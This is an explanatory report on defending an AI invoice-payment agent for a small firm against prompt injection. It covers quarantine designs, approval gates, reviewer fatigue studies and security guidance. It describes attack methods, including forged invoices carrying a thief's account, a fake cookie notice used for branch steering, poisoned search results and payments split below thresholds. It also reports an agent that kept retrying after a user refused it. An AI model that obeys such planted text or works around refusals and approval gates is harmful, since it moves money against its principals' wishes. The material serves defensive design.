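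*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) describes COBRA, a defence for browser agents. COBRA requires any value that matters for security to come from the user's request or from a source that the plan has authorised. If neither can supply the value, COBRA asks the user while writing the plan. The researchers tested this rule with 33 attacks. With the rule switched off, 55% of the harmful actions went through, and with the complete system none did.

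### When the next step depends on what a document says

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls would complete it whatever the documents contain. "Send my last three emails to Priya" is data-independent, but "Do what the landlord's letter asks" isn't, because the planner has to read the letter before it can choose a tool. The landlord, or whoever forged the letter, can then influence every later step.

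The researchers classify 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks as data-dependent, compared with 5% of its office tasks. Many of these banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES fails these by design, because it is meant to block payments requested by a file. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by 11 researchers who openly accept this trade-off and propose designs that deliberately stop an agent from carrying out arbitrary tasks.

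Typed answers are a partial solution. Larkfield's planner could have the quarantined model classify a supplier's letter as an invoice, a reminder or something else. The planner then receives only that label and none of the letter's text. Costa and colleagues describe this method but did not test how well it works, because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it.

An attacker who writes the letter still controls the answer, so Larkfield should allow only options that would be acceptable if the attacker had picked them. "Pay the amount on the purchase order to the account on file" and "leave it for the manager" meet that condition, but "pay the amount in the letter" doesn't. Each extra question also exposes the planner to more of the letter's content. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 cases, and a planner that received the text one character at a time would end up with the whole message.

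An agent can also pass a benchmark task by luck. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks for a password change if there is a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions, which outsiders can write, but left the amounts and dates visible. The planner classified a transaction as suspicious from its amount alone and changed the password. The benchmark counted this as a success, although the agent had never read the descriptions.

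### Quarantine for agents that use a browser

A browser agent meets this difficulty at almost every step, because it has to see a page before it can choose where to click. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write out in advance what to do in different cases, such as when a login page or a cookie notice appears. The quarantined model reads the screen and identifies which case applies, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. The plans for operating a computer averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for CaMeL's AgentDojo plans.

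Of 109 computer tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without quarantine, the quarantined version completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts. The first-attempt figure is the relevant one for payments, because a failed attempt may already have sent money. The fixed plan used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, while a version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it sent the whole history back to the planner at every step.

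Branches also give attackers a new way to manipulate the agent. In what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, the attacker uses false information to make the agent take a branch already in the plan. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included dismissing cookie notices, so when the quarantined model found the fake one, the agent clicked it and landed on the attacker's website. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's code and asking another model for a second opinion, but neither reliably stopped such attacks.

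In COBRA, the planner lists the websites, operations and values that each branch may use before the agent sees any page. Software outside the browser then checks every outgoing web request and tool call against that list. Zingrillo and colleagues tested COBRA on 101 tasks they designed. Attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% of the time against the earlier quarantined design. None of the 199 attacks on COBRA succeeded, and it wrongly blocked four of 138 harmless runs.

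The first two percentages come from agents that used a small open model to look at the screen, so they probably overstate the danger for the best current agents. The researchers also designed both the attacks and the defence. A comparison on WASP, another team's benchmark, is more informative because it includes a failure. When COBRA had only a list of the websites the task allowed, it blocked the five attacks that led to other sites but none of the 14 that misused the permitted site. With a list of each site's operations, it blocked all 19. Larkfield would face the same problem if its agent used the bank's website, where checking a balance and adding a payee use the same address.

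COBRA also lowers the agent's success rate. With Claude Sonnet 5 as both planner and reader, the agent completed 38.8% of 361 computer tasks within five attempts, at about 63 cents a task. The same model without quarantine completed 51.0%. With GPT-5 as planner and the small open model as reader, the agent completed 36.8% at 33 cents a task.

COBRA can't guarantee a maximum charge at some shops, because their checkout requests contain only product codes and the total appears only on the screen. COBRA then has to read the price from the page, where an advertisement or a review can display a false one. A limit on the payment card still works, because the issuer sees the real charge.

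PRUDENTIA did better on the web, but on easier tasks. Kolluri and colleagues ran it on 84 WASP cases with each of four models. Planted text diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. It never diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks. But the user's task was always to post a comment or upvote a post, which an agent can do without reading what other users wrote. The results don't cover much harder tasks, such as choosing a product from its reviews.

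### Labels and separate indexes for a shared drive

Larkfield's agent finds invoices by searching a drive, so the quarantine also has to cover what the search returns. The search tool should return each passage with a label based on the account that uploaded the file. When software copies a file, for instance from the inbox to the drive, it has to copy the label too. Otherwise a stranger's attachment is labeled as coming from the mail system. Tallam and Miller suggest a special tag for uploaded files that would keep values from those files out of irreversible actions unless someone with the right authority makes an exception.

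Labels help only if a policy uses them. One simple policy is to keep two search indexes. Larkfield could put contracts, purchase orders and supplier records in a reviewed index that only the two clerks can add to, and everything else in an open index. The agent would search only the reviewed index for payment terms and supplier details. It would search the open index only for new invoices, and a quarantined model would read the results.

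When a question goes to the reviewed index, the forged invoice can no longer appear in the results, however well its author has matched the search terms. The access rights ensure this without relying on an estimated success rate, but only as long as the clerks let nothing false through. Changing the search method, for instance to hybrid retrieval, makes such an attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

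Because the agent can't rely on unreviewed documents, its information may be incomplete or out of date. If a supplier announces new payment terms in a letter, the agent will keep using the old terms until someone reviews the letter. The delay depends on how often clerks review the queue. If they review new files every afternoon and the agent runs every morning, review delays a file by at most one working day. Reviewing only the documents that the agent relies on for facts keeps the queue short, since ordinary invoices can stay in the open index.

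Costa and colleagues mention the option of marking a document as trusted once a detection program has passed it, but they warn that relying on detectors can weaken the guarantee. If Larkfield let such a program do the reviewing, an attacker who found wording that it missed would get a "trusted" label on a malicious document, which is worse than no label.

Where reviewed documents can't answer a question, Larkfield can make the search tolerate some planted passages. A model reads each retrieved passage in a separate session and gives its own answer, and software takes the most common one. If k passages come back, m of them are planted, and every genuine passage supports the right answer, the right answer wins whenever:

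m < k / 2

With five passages, the method tolerates two planted ones. It works well against a single passage that claims all the others are outdated, because that passage can't influence how the model reads the rest. It fails against an attacker who fills all five places, as Zou and colleagues did in their experiments. It also needs five readings instead of one. And it favours old information: if Dunmore does change its terms, four old contracts will outvote one new letter. Voting therefore suits stable facts that many independent documents repeat, but not bank details.

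These measures have less evidence behind them than FIDES itself. AgentDojo's agents read a small set of files and emails, and the researchers already knew which fields were vulnerable, so the tests don't show how accurately a company could label the contents of a drive that 60 people use.

### Expiry and removal of memories

An agent's memory needs the same labels. Suppose the agent reads the forged invoice on Monday and stores a note that Dunmore has a new account. If the note enters Tuesday's context without a label, the planner will treat it as trusted, and the quarantine will have failed. The note should keep the invoice's label, and software should hide it in a variable, as it did the invoice.

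Labels also make it easier to remove the copies that an agent makes of a false note. If every note lists the documents behind it, software can find and delete everything that descends from the forged invoice. The software will delete too much, because a cautious system gives each new note the labels of everything in the context at the time, so one bad file makes every note written while it was in the context suspect. Costa and colleagues describe a more precise approach, from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, that identifies the messages that influenced an answer and rewrites the answer from those alone.

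An expiry date removes planted notes that nobody has discovered. If Larkfield deletes every note after seven days, a false one can mislead the agent for a week at most, as long as copies keep the original's date. Otherwise, an agent that rewrites its notes every Monday would keep the false one indefinitely. Useful notes also expire, such as a record that one supplier always bills in two parts. A clerk can move such a note into the reviewed index, where it doesn't expire and the agent can't alter it.

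## Deciding which actions a person must approve

Quarantine and tool limits still let some bad payments through, such as a payment to a genuine supplier for valves nobody ordered. An approval gate can stop these by making a payment wait until a person accepts or refuses it. If nobody responds, the money stays in the account, whereas a hold releases it unless someone cancels. Larkfield has to choose which requests need approval, and it can't assume the manager will spot every bad one.

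### What each approval rule catches

| Payments that need approval | What the rule catches | What it misses | Requests a month at Larkfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| All payments | Any bad payment that the reviewer recognises | Changes to records, and anything she overlooks | 40 |
| Payments over $2,000 | Large forgeries, or a $4,800 bill entered as $48,000 | Forgeries and duplicates for $2,000 or less | 8 |
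| Payments to new or changed accounts | Forged invoices with a thief's account number | Duplicate, inflated or invented bills from known suppliers | 3, plus any changes |
| Payments by irreversible methods | Losses that Larkfield couldn't recover | Reversible payments that nobody questions in time | 40, if Larkfield pays every supplier by bank transfer |
| Payments influenced by untrusted content | Planted instructions and false invoice details | The agent's mistakes with trusted data, and text with the wrong label | 40, if every amount comes from an invoice |

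A threshold leaves Larkfield's worst-case loss at $15,000, because an attacker can make many small payments that are each below it. The software should apply the threshold to the total for each invoice, so that the agent can't avoid approval by splitting a large bill. The rule for new and changed accounts applies to payments of any amount.

The rule for untrusted content depends on accurate labels. Kolluri and colleagues found that label tracking can greatly reduce the number of approvals, but Larkfield would benefit only if software could match most invoices with purchase orders.

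General advice on agents tends to favour asking a person to approve every payment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts purchases among the irreversible actions that always need approval. It also recommends that the agent ask when it has low confidence in its reading of the request. That helps with ambiguous instructions, but planted text can make an agent confident in a wrong answer, so high confidence shouldn't be a reason to skip approval.

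UT Austin's course slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* assume that people will click through routine prompts, and advise deciding in advance which actions must never become routine. At Larkfield, these include changing bank details, raising a cap and creating a standing authorisation. None of them moves money immediately, so a rule that covers only payments would miss them.

### What the reviewer has to see

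A request can look harmless when the reason to refuse it lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some supplier invoices. Planted text makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains more than the totals.

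The researchers had 80 volunteers review requests on one of four screens, with 20 people per screen. Each person made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's restrictions.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
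| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the action's effect linked to the relevant steps | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. It is unclear whether the linked statement helped, because the adjusted results are compatible with anything from 20 percentage points fewer bad approvals to 4 points more. When the problem depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests with each of the last two screens.

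Half of the requests these volunteers saw were bad. A manager who sees one bad request a year would probably be less alert, so the study is better evidence for what to put on the screen than for how many forgeries she would catch.

Suppose Larkfield's payment tool still accepted an account number from an invoice, and the agent asked to pay the forged Dunmore bill. The manager's screen should then show something like this.

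| What she needs to know | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| The payment that the bank will execute | $4,800 to Dunmore Valves, account ending 7731 |
| The source of each value | The amount matches a purchase order. The account number appears only in a file that someone uploaded through the public link on Sunday night. |
| Changes since the last payment | Earlier payments to Dunmore went to an account ending 2095 |
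| Whether Larkfield can reverse it | The bank can attempt a reversal, but nobody guarantees the money's return |

The third row is the most useful here, because few people would recognise an account number alone. More detail doesn't always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that 31 of 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files involved approval prompts that gave the user too little information. Some prompts showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to "pay batch 17" would have the same fault.

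Ordinary software should fill in the approval screen from the payment request, the upload log and the supplier records. A summary written by the agent is weak evidence because it comes from the same model that read the planted text. If the forged invoice contains a claim that the accounts department has confirmed Dunmore's new bank, the agent may mistakenly describe the account as confirmed.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the automated reviewer for its coding agent, Claude Code, sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations or the results its tools returned. Anthropic withholds the explanations because they could persuade the reviewer to allow a dangerous action. In a test with actions that went beyond the user's request, the reviewer performed worse when it also saw the explanations and results. People may react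 differently, but Larkfield can still show the facts first and put the agent's explanation in a separate box below them.

### An approval for one exact payment

EU payment rules tie a customer's approval to the payment details she saw, a requirement called dynamic linking. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of those rules, requires that the payer see the amount and the payee. Changing either one invalidates the authentication code.

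Larkfield can apply the same principle to its own gate. When the manager approves a payment, the software stores a digital fingerprint of the account number, the amount and the invoice file. Just before sending the money, it calculates the fingerprint again and stops the payment if the two differ. The fingerprint has to include the account number. If it covered only the name "Dunmore Valves", someone could change the supplier record after the approval and redirect the payment.

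Even a small change to an approved action should cancel the approval, because the software can't distinguish a harmless correction from an attack. The approval should also work only once and expire soon, for instance at the end of the next working day, so that the agent can't reuse it or save it for later.

The manager could also approve a whole day's payments together. The European Banking Authority notes that the authentication for a batch has to be specific to the total and to the individual payees. The total alone wouldn't be enough, because replacing a payee's account with a thief's doesn't change the total. A batch saves clicks, but the manager still has to check every payment. If a payee's account details have changed, the software should take that payment out of the batch for separate approval.

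### How often people accept requests

Most of the usage data on agents comes from programming. Anthropic reported in its earlier account of auto mode that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would accept 97% of requests if 97% deserved approval. Users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed. They may examine plans more carefully than commands because plans are less frequent and easier to understand, or plans may need more correction.

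Many users eventually stop reviewing individual actions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same period, the share of steps they interrupt rises from about 5% to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, with experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may instead reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

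Stepping in after an agent has acted can work for code, because a programmer can often restore an earlier version, but it works badly for a bank transfer, because the money may already be impossible to recover.

### How well people spot a bad request

Finding out what reviewers miss requires planting bad requests. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

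Anthropic used these results to justify making its automated reviewer the default, so it has an interest in people scoring poorly. A manager responsible for Larkfield's money would probably do better than the testers, who had little to lose in a test environment. The decline over a session is more relevant to her, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

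*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending reviewers more requests can make an agent less safe, because reviewers tire. Anthropic's figures show how this could happen. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of the bad requests she sees when she sees only a few requests, and 5% when she sees them all. She would then catch more bad requests if a rule selected which requests she reviewed, provided it sent her at least 30% of the bad ones.

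Fewer requests don't always lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve every action accepted 40.3% of those overreaching actions. About a third let the agent buy an unrequested $25 airport lounge pass, and a similar share let it buy $12 travel insurance.

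Another group first set standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but accepted 66.8% of the unrequested actions that reached them.

The study took about 11 minutes, so participants had little time to tire, and some may have wanted the insurance. Yan also recruited extra participants for the standing-rules group alone, which weakens the comparison. Still, the result suggests that Larkfield should set rules in advance where it can. For example, if a rule bars the agent from ever changing bank details, nobody has to make the right decision each time it tries.

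People can also miss a problem while they are working closely with the agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised. One AI travel agent inflated a competitor's price to favour a particular company. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual. With a single disclaimer at the start, participants noticed something in 8.6% of cases. A reminder beside every answer raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25%. Technical professionals did slightly worse than the others.

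That study suggests that an interruption works better than a standing notice, but that most people will still miss the problem. Its percentages don't predict how a payment reviewer would perform, because nobody in the study had to approve a payment. People's confidence isn't a useful guide either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a controlled study with 36 participants, people were often highly confident while missing hidden defects in an agent's programming work.

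An automated reviewer could help. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of the commands in the test with paid testers, although an earlier version had let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. In those misses, the earlier version often identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed. A reviewer that isn't given the invoice can't determine whether Larkfield owes $4,800. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

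Larkfield can measure its manager's accuracy. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long each approval takes and how often reviewers change or reject a request. It also recommends planting incorrect requests that software blocks before they do harm. If the manager approves a $3,000 payment in two seconds, she hasn't compared it with the invoice. If Larkfield plants one incorrect request a month and she catches all 12 in a year, her true miss rate could still be as high as 22%.

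### Older evidence on warnings and invoice fraud

Research on security warnings supports the concern about habit. Studies from 2010 to 2013, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that few people read or understood the permission screens shown during software installation, and that people readily accepted consent notices that looked familiar. The effect of a warning also depended strongly on its design.

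Those percentages wouldn't apply to payments. A person installing software wants to get past the screen, while a manager approving payments reviews them as part of her job and has an order to compare with the invoice. But she expects nearly every request to be genuine, which makes it easy to approve one without checking it.

Invoice fraud is closer to Larkfield's problem. According to US prosecutors, a Lithuanian man, Evaldas Rimasauskas, posed as a hardware supplier between 2013 and 2015 and obtained more than $100 million from two internet companies, which later identified themselves as Google and Facebook. The case shows that staff at large companies can accept forged invoices even when no AI is involved. It is hard to know how often staff catch them, because companies rarely publish failed attempts.

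An agent may make a forgery harder to spot. A clerk who opens a fraudulent email might notice an odd phrase or a blurred logo. If the agent turns that email into a tidy payment request, those clues disappear. The approval screen should therefore link to the original document.

### Larkfield's monthly load

If every payment needs approval, the manager receives 40 requests a month. If only payments over $2,000 and payments to new payees need approval, she receives at most 11: eight for the large invoices and three for the new payees. A large invoice from a new payee needs only one request, which lowers the total. Each change to an existing supplier's bank details can add a request.

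Suppose she needs three minutes to compare each request with the invoice and the order. Reviewing every request takes two hours a month, and the selective rule takes 33 minutes. Both totals exclude the 15 minutes needed to enter and confirm each new payee.

Two requests per working day are far fewer than the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers did worst, so habit is a bigger risk for Larkfield than fatigue within a day. Suppose one attack a year produces one bad request. If the manager reviews everything, she has to find it among 480 requests. Under the selective rule, she has to find it among 132, but it reaches her only if it involves a large amount or a new account.

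The selective rule leaves 29 payments a month unreviewed. They all go to suppliers whose accounts someone has already confirmed, so the main risks are duplicate and inflated bills. Larkfield has time to review these as well. A company with 4,000 invoices a month would need 200 hours a month to review them all, and its reviewers may become less accurate at that volume.

### Keeping approvals out of the agent's reach

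Approvals and changes to spending limits must go through a channel the agent can't reach. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an approval gate can guarantee human approval only if it relies on something outside the agent's control, such as a separate trusted device.

Circle, which provides cryptocurrency wallets for agents, warns customers in its documentation never to give an agent unrestricted access to their email account, because Circle sends login codes there. It tells customers to enter each code themselves. Circle also requires a second, single-use code when a customer sets a spending policy.

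Approval requests and codes, like the alerts about held payments, can't go only to the accounts inbox, because the agent reads it. The manager could approve payments in an app on her own phone, with a login she has never stored on the agent's computer. The phone should get the payee and amount it displays from the payment software or the bank. If the agent could change that display, the manager might approve one payment while the software sent another.

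The agent also shouldn't be able to change the gate's settings, including the $2,000 threshold, the list of reviewers and the phone number that receives the requests. To raise the daily cap, the manager should use the same protected channel, and a second person should confirm the change.

### Call-backs and second reviewers

A screen can show the manager that an account number is new, but not whether the supplier owns the account. To confirm ownership, she has to call the supplier on a number already on file, in a record that the agent can't edit. An incoming call doesn't count, even if the caller knows the invoice number.

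She should ask the supplier to read out the new account number. If she reads it out herself and asks whether it's right, a busy employee at the supplier may just say yes. Larkfield should record who made the call, whom they spoke to and when. The call confirms the account, but she still has to check the amount and whether the goods arrived.

A second reviewer helps most if the two people check different things. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people using the screen with the full log missed 32.5% of bad requests. If two reviewers each missed that share and their mistakes were independent, about 11% of bad requests would get past both. If they looked at the same misleading screen, or the second assumed that the first had checked, the rate could stay close to 32.5%. Larkfield could have a warehouse worker confirm the delivery and the manager confirm the account.

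The software should require two separate logins and prevent anyone from filling both roles. This also makes it harder for a dishonest employee to add a false supplier and approve the payment. Two reviewers for all 11 requests would mean 22 reviews a month, or 14 if Larkfield used a second reviewer only for the three new payees.

### When nobody answers

An unanswered request should count as a refusal. If the software approved payments automatically after a deadline, an attacker could wait for a holiday weekend, when nobody may be there to refuse.

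The agent can set aside an unanswered approval request and continue with payments that don't need approval. Repeated refusals are a reason to stop the agent altogether. When Anthropic's automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks a person what to do, or shuts down if it is running without anyone to ask.

A refusal also has to apply to later attempts. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes an agent that tried another approach after a user refused several requests. The user couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the limit. At Larkfield, refusing a payment should block every payment for that invoice until a person reopens it.

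Waiting for approval can lead to late fees. If the manager is away for two weeks and nobody replaces her, about four of the month's large invoices could become overdue. At the 1.5% late fee assumed earlier, the fees on those invoices would be $180, and late payments to one or two new payees would add about $20. If every payment needed approval, the fees could reach $360.

Larkfield can avoid most of this by naming a deputy. It should test the arrangement before the manager goes away. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests measuring how long a person takes to acknowledge a request, how long they need before they can take over competently, and what the agent does while it waits. The deputy also needs a separate login. If the manager lends out her phone instead, the log will name her as the reviewer, and Larkfield won't know who approved a bad payment.

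## Combining limits, quarantine and approval

Larkfield could adopt every control described so far, but each one costs money, takes time or prevents some useful work, and one strict limit can make another check unnecessary. Security researchers have proposed two short rules for spotting dangerous combinations of abilities. Both are useful for a payment agent, though neither accounts for how much money is at stake.

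### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving one agent private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read planted text, collect the private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* that the trifecta covers only stolen data. The thief who forged the Dunmore invoice only needs the agent to send money, not to reveal anything from Larkfield's files.

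Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to harmful actions. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally. Changing state means altering something that lasts, such as a supplier's record or a bank balance.

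A new session starts with an empty context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires a person to approve the agent's actions or another reliable check to validate them.

Larkfield's agent has all three, because it reads invoices that strangers can upload (A), has access to the company's bank account (B) and makes payments (C). Larkfield could remove A by showing the agent only documents that a clerk has reviewed. It could remove B by connecting the agent to a simulated bank, but that is useful only for testing. It could restrict C by letting the agent pay only suppliers on a list that the agent can't edit, or by making it wait for the manager's approval. These options correspond to Meta's example, in which an email assistant may write only to trusted recipients or must wait until a person has checked the draft.

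Starting a new session doesn't end the agent's exposure to untrusted text if the agent carries over a summary of that text, as the section on quarantine showed.

Meta allows an agent to swap one property for another within a session, provided it can't swap back. For example, an agent could do research on the open web, then lose its ability to communicate and gain access to internal systems. Larkfield's agent could likewise look up a supplier online and then read the company's records, but it couldn't pay anyone until a new session began without the web text.

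### Willison's objection to the rule

Willison welcomed the Rule of Two but soon found a flaw in Meta's original diagram, which labelled the combination of A and C as "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text (A) and can act on it (C) may do harm without any private data. For example, an agent that holds a $60 prepaid card and knows nothing about its owner can still give the $60 to a thief.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, whether or not it contains private data. An agent without B can therefore act only on systems that aren't sensitive, such as an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

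Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, and it makes the rule much simpler for payments. A payment tool is a sensitive system (B) and using it changes state (C), so any agent that can pay has both properties. The only property left to remove is reading untrusted content (A). An agent that can pay therefore shouldn't read untrusted content in the same session unless a person or a reliable check can stop the payment.

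This is good advice for Larkfield, but it doesn't distinguish between the $60 card and the $80,000 account. Meta also warns that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may confirm a warning without thinking. Larkfield still has to calculate its worst-case loss and decide how much of it to accept.

### What companies and public bodies recommend

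Google's advice, in a 2025 paper by Díaz, Kern and Olive, is to have ordinary software check each action before the agent carries it out. In one example, the software blocks purchases over $500 and asks the user to confirm those between $100 and $500. Willison (2025) quotes the paper at length in *An Introduction to Google’s Approach to AI Agent Security*. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the protections in Google's browser.

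OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service employee who will sometimes meet dishonest customers. A company expects some of these customers to succeed, so its software limits the refunds an employee can give. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human would have in the same job and giving the agent the same ones.

Anthropic lists plan review, approval procedures, adjustable tool permissions and models that pause before high-impact actions as safeguards. According to the newsletter privacypointers, users can set each tool to "allow", "approve" or "block". ZenML's *Containment Architectures for AI Agents Across Product Lines* summarises Anthropic's isolation methods, which include closed environments and control of outgoing traffic. In at least one incident Anthropic reported, data left through approved web domains, so a list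 of approved destinations wasn't enough to prevent leaks.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) is joint guidance from six cyber-security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In one of its scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because the trusted agent carried out every action.

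The agencies recommend starting with the risk lists of OWASP, a software security non-profit, to work out how an agent could be attacked. They add that OWASP's 2025 list for language models may miss some threats specific to agents. That list includes "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires.

Financial rules written for human customers also apply to some of these payments. EU rules make a customer's approval valid only for the exact amount and payee. They let a bank skip this approval for online payments of up to €30, but only until the payments since the last approval total €100 or number five.

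| Source | Scoped tools | Isolation | Approval | Spending limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Least privilege, in addition to the Rule of Two | Remove one of the three properties | When an agent has all three | – |
| Google | Only the powers the task requires | Chrome restricts which sites the agent can read and act on | Irreversible actions and significant payments | In one example, no purchase over $500 |
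| OpenAI | Rate each tool by risk | Pass on only fixed fields from untrusted text | Payments, or every operation of a connected tool | Fixed limits, as on an employee's refunds |
| Anthropic | Separate permissions for each tool | Closed environments and control of outgoing traffic | Plans and high-impact actions | – |
| National cyber-security agencies | Least privilege, with temporary credentials for high-impact actions | Separate agents for separate functions | High-impact actions and those that are hard to reverse | Limits on the rate of use |
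| OWASP | Fewest possible tools and permissions | Keep outside content separate and marked | High-risk actions | Limits on the rate of actions |
| EU payment rules | – | – | The exact amount and payee | Small payments without a check, up to a total or a count |

The technical recommendations broadly agree that an agent should have only the access it needs and that someone should approve its most consequential actions. None of them relies on the model alone to resist planted text.

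### Where the recommendations conflict

The sources disagree most clearly on whether Larkfield should let an agent pay at all. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and paying suppliers from the company's main account is hard to describe that way. Meta's travel assistant, by contrast, can pay a deposit once the user confirms it. The agencies also explain how to approve high-impact actions, so they evidently expect some organisations to go beyond their general advice.

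Recommendations also differ on how many approvals to require. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* tells developers to have users confirm every operation, including those that only read data, by tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to software. If Larkfield's agent used four reading operations and one payment per invoice, the manager would receive 200 requests a month instead of the 11 under a rule for large payments and new payees. Willison prefers Google's approach because people who receive constant requests begin to click "yes" to everything. The tests of reviewers described earlier give that concern some support.

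A threshold alone doesn't limit the number of purchases below it. In the Google example, where the threshold is $100, an attacker could make a hundred purchases of $99 and spend $9,900 without a single confirmation. The EU rule prevents this by also counting the total, and Larkfield should do the same.

Opinions also differ on using one AI model to check another. The agencies suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy and requiring several agents to approve moderately important actions. Chrome uses a separate model to compare each proposed action with the user's goal. Parker explains that this model receives only a description of the action, not the page's text, so an attacker can't address it directly. The model could detect that an agent was buying a television when the user wanted a T-shirt, but it would be unlikely to detect that a planted review had influenced the agent's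 choice between two T-shirts.

Google concedes in its paper that such checks aren't enough on their own for critical or irreversible actions, and Willison doubts they add much. Larkfield can still use one to make attacks less frequent, but shouldn't lower its estimate of the worst-case loss because of it.

A smaller difference is who decides when the agent should ask for approval. The agencies want the system's designers or operators to decide, whereas Anthropic also trains its models to pause by themselves. Larkfield can use both if the model's own pauses only add to the fixed rules, so that a $3,000 payment still waits for the manager even when the model doesn't pause.

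### Four ways to set up Larkfield's agent

Larkfield can compare four set-ups. In all of them, an attack lasts 48 hours and spans three calendar days, and Larkfield recovers none of the money. The agent can't change its limits, the supplier records or the approval settings. In the last two set-ups, the $5,000 daily cap also covers payments that the manager approves.

| Set-up | Most it could lose without any approval | Most it could lose if the manager approves everything | Approvals a month |
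|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | $80,000 | $80,000 | 0 |
| A $5,000 daily cap | $15,000 | $15,000 | 0 |
| Approval for payments over $2,000 and for new payees; other payments limited to $2,000 a day in total | $6,000 | $15,000 | At most 11 |
| Approval for every payment | $0 | $15,000 | 40 |

The daily cap reduces the worst-case loss by $65,000 and requires nothing from the manager. The third set-up protects another $9,000, but that protection is only as good as her review of the requests. If approved payments didn't count toward the $5,000 cap, a careless reviewer could approve enough to empty the account, and Larkfield's worst-case loss would again be $80,000.

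The $2,000 daily allowance in the third set-up also slows payments. It covers two $750 invoices a day, so the agent needs 15 or 16 working days to pay the month's small bills to known suppliers. This works if the due dates are spread out. If ten of these bills are due on the same day, the agent can pay only two and has to send the other eight to the manager, adding to her 11 approvals.

To compare running costs, suppose again that one attack a year reaches the agent and one in twenty succeeds. An attacker who succeeds tries to take everything the limits allow. The manager misses a quarter, by value, of the bad payments she sees, which is close to the best result in the study of approval screens by Hossain and colleagues. Her time costs $40 an hour and each review takes three minutes.

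| Set-up | Expected loss a year | Cost of reviews a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| A $5,000 daily cap | $750 | $0 | $750 |
| Selective approval | $413 | $264 | $677 |
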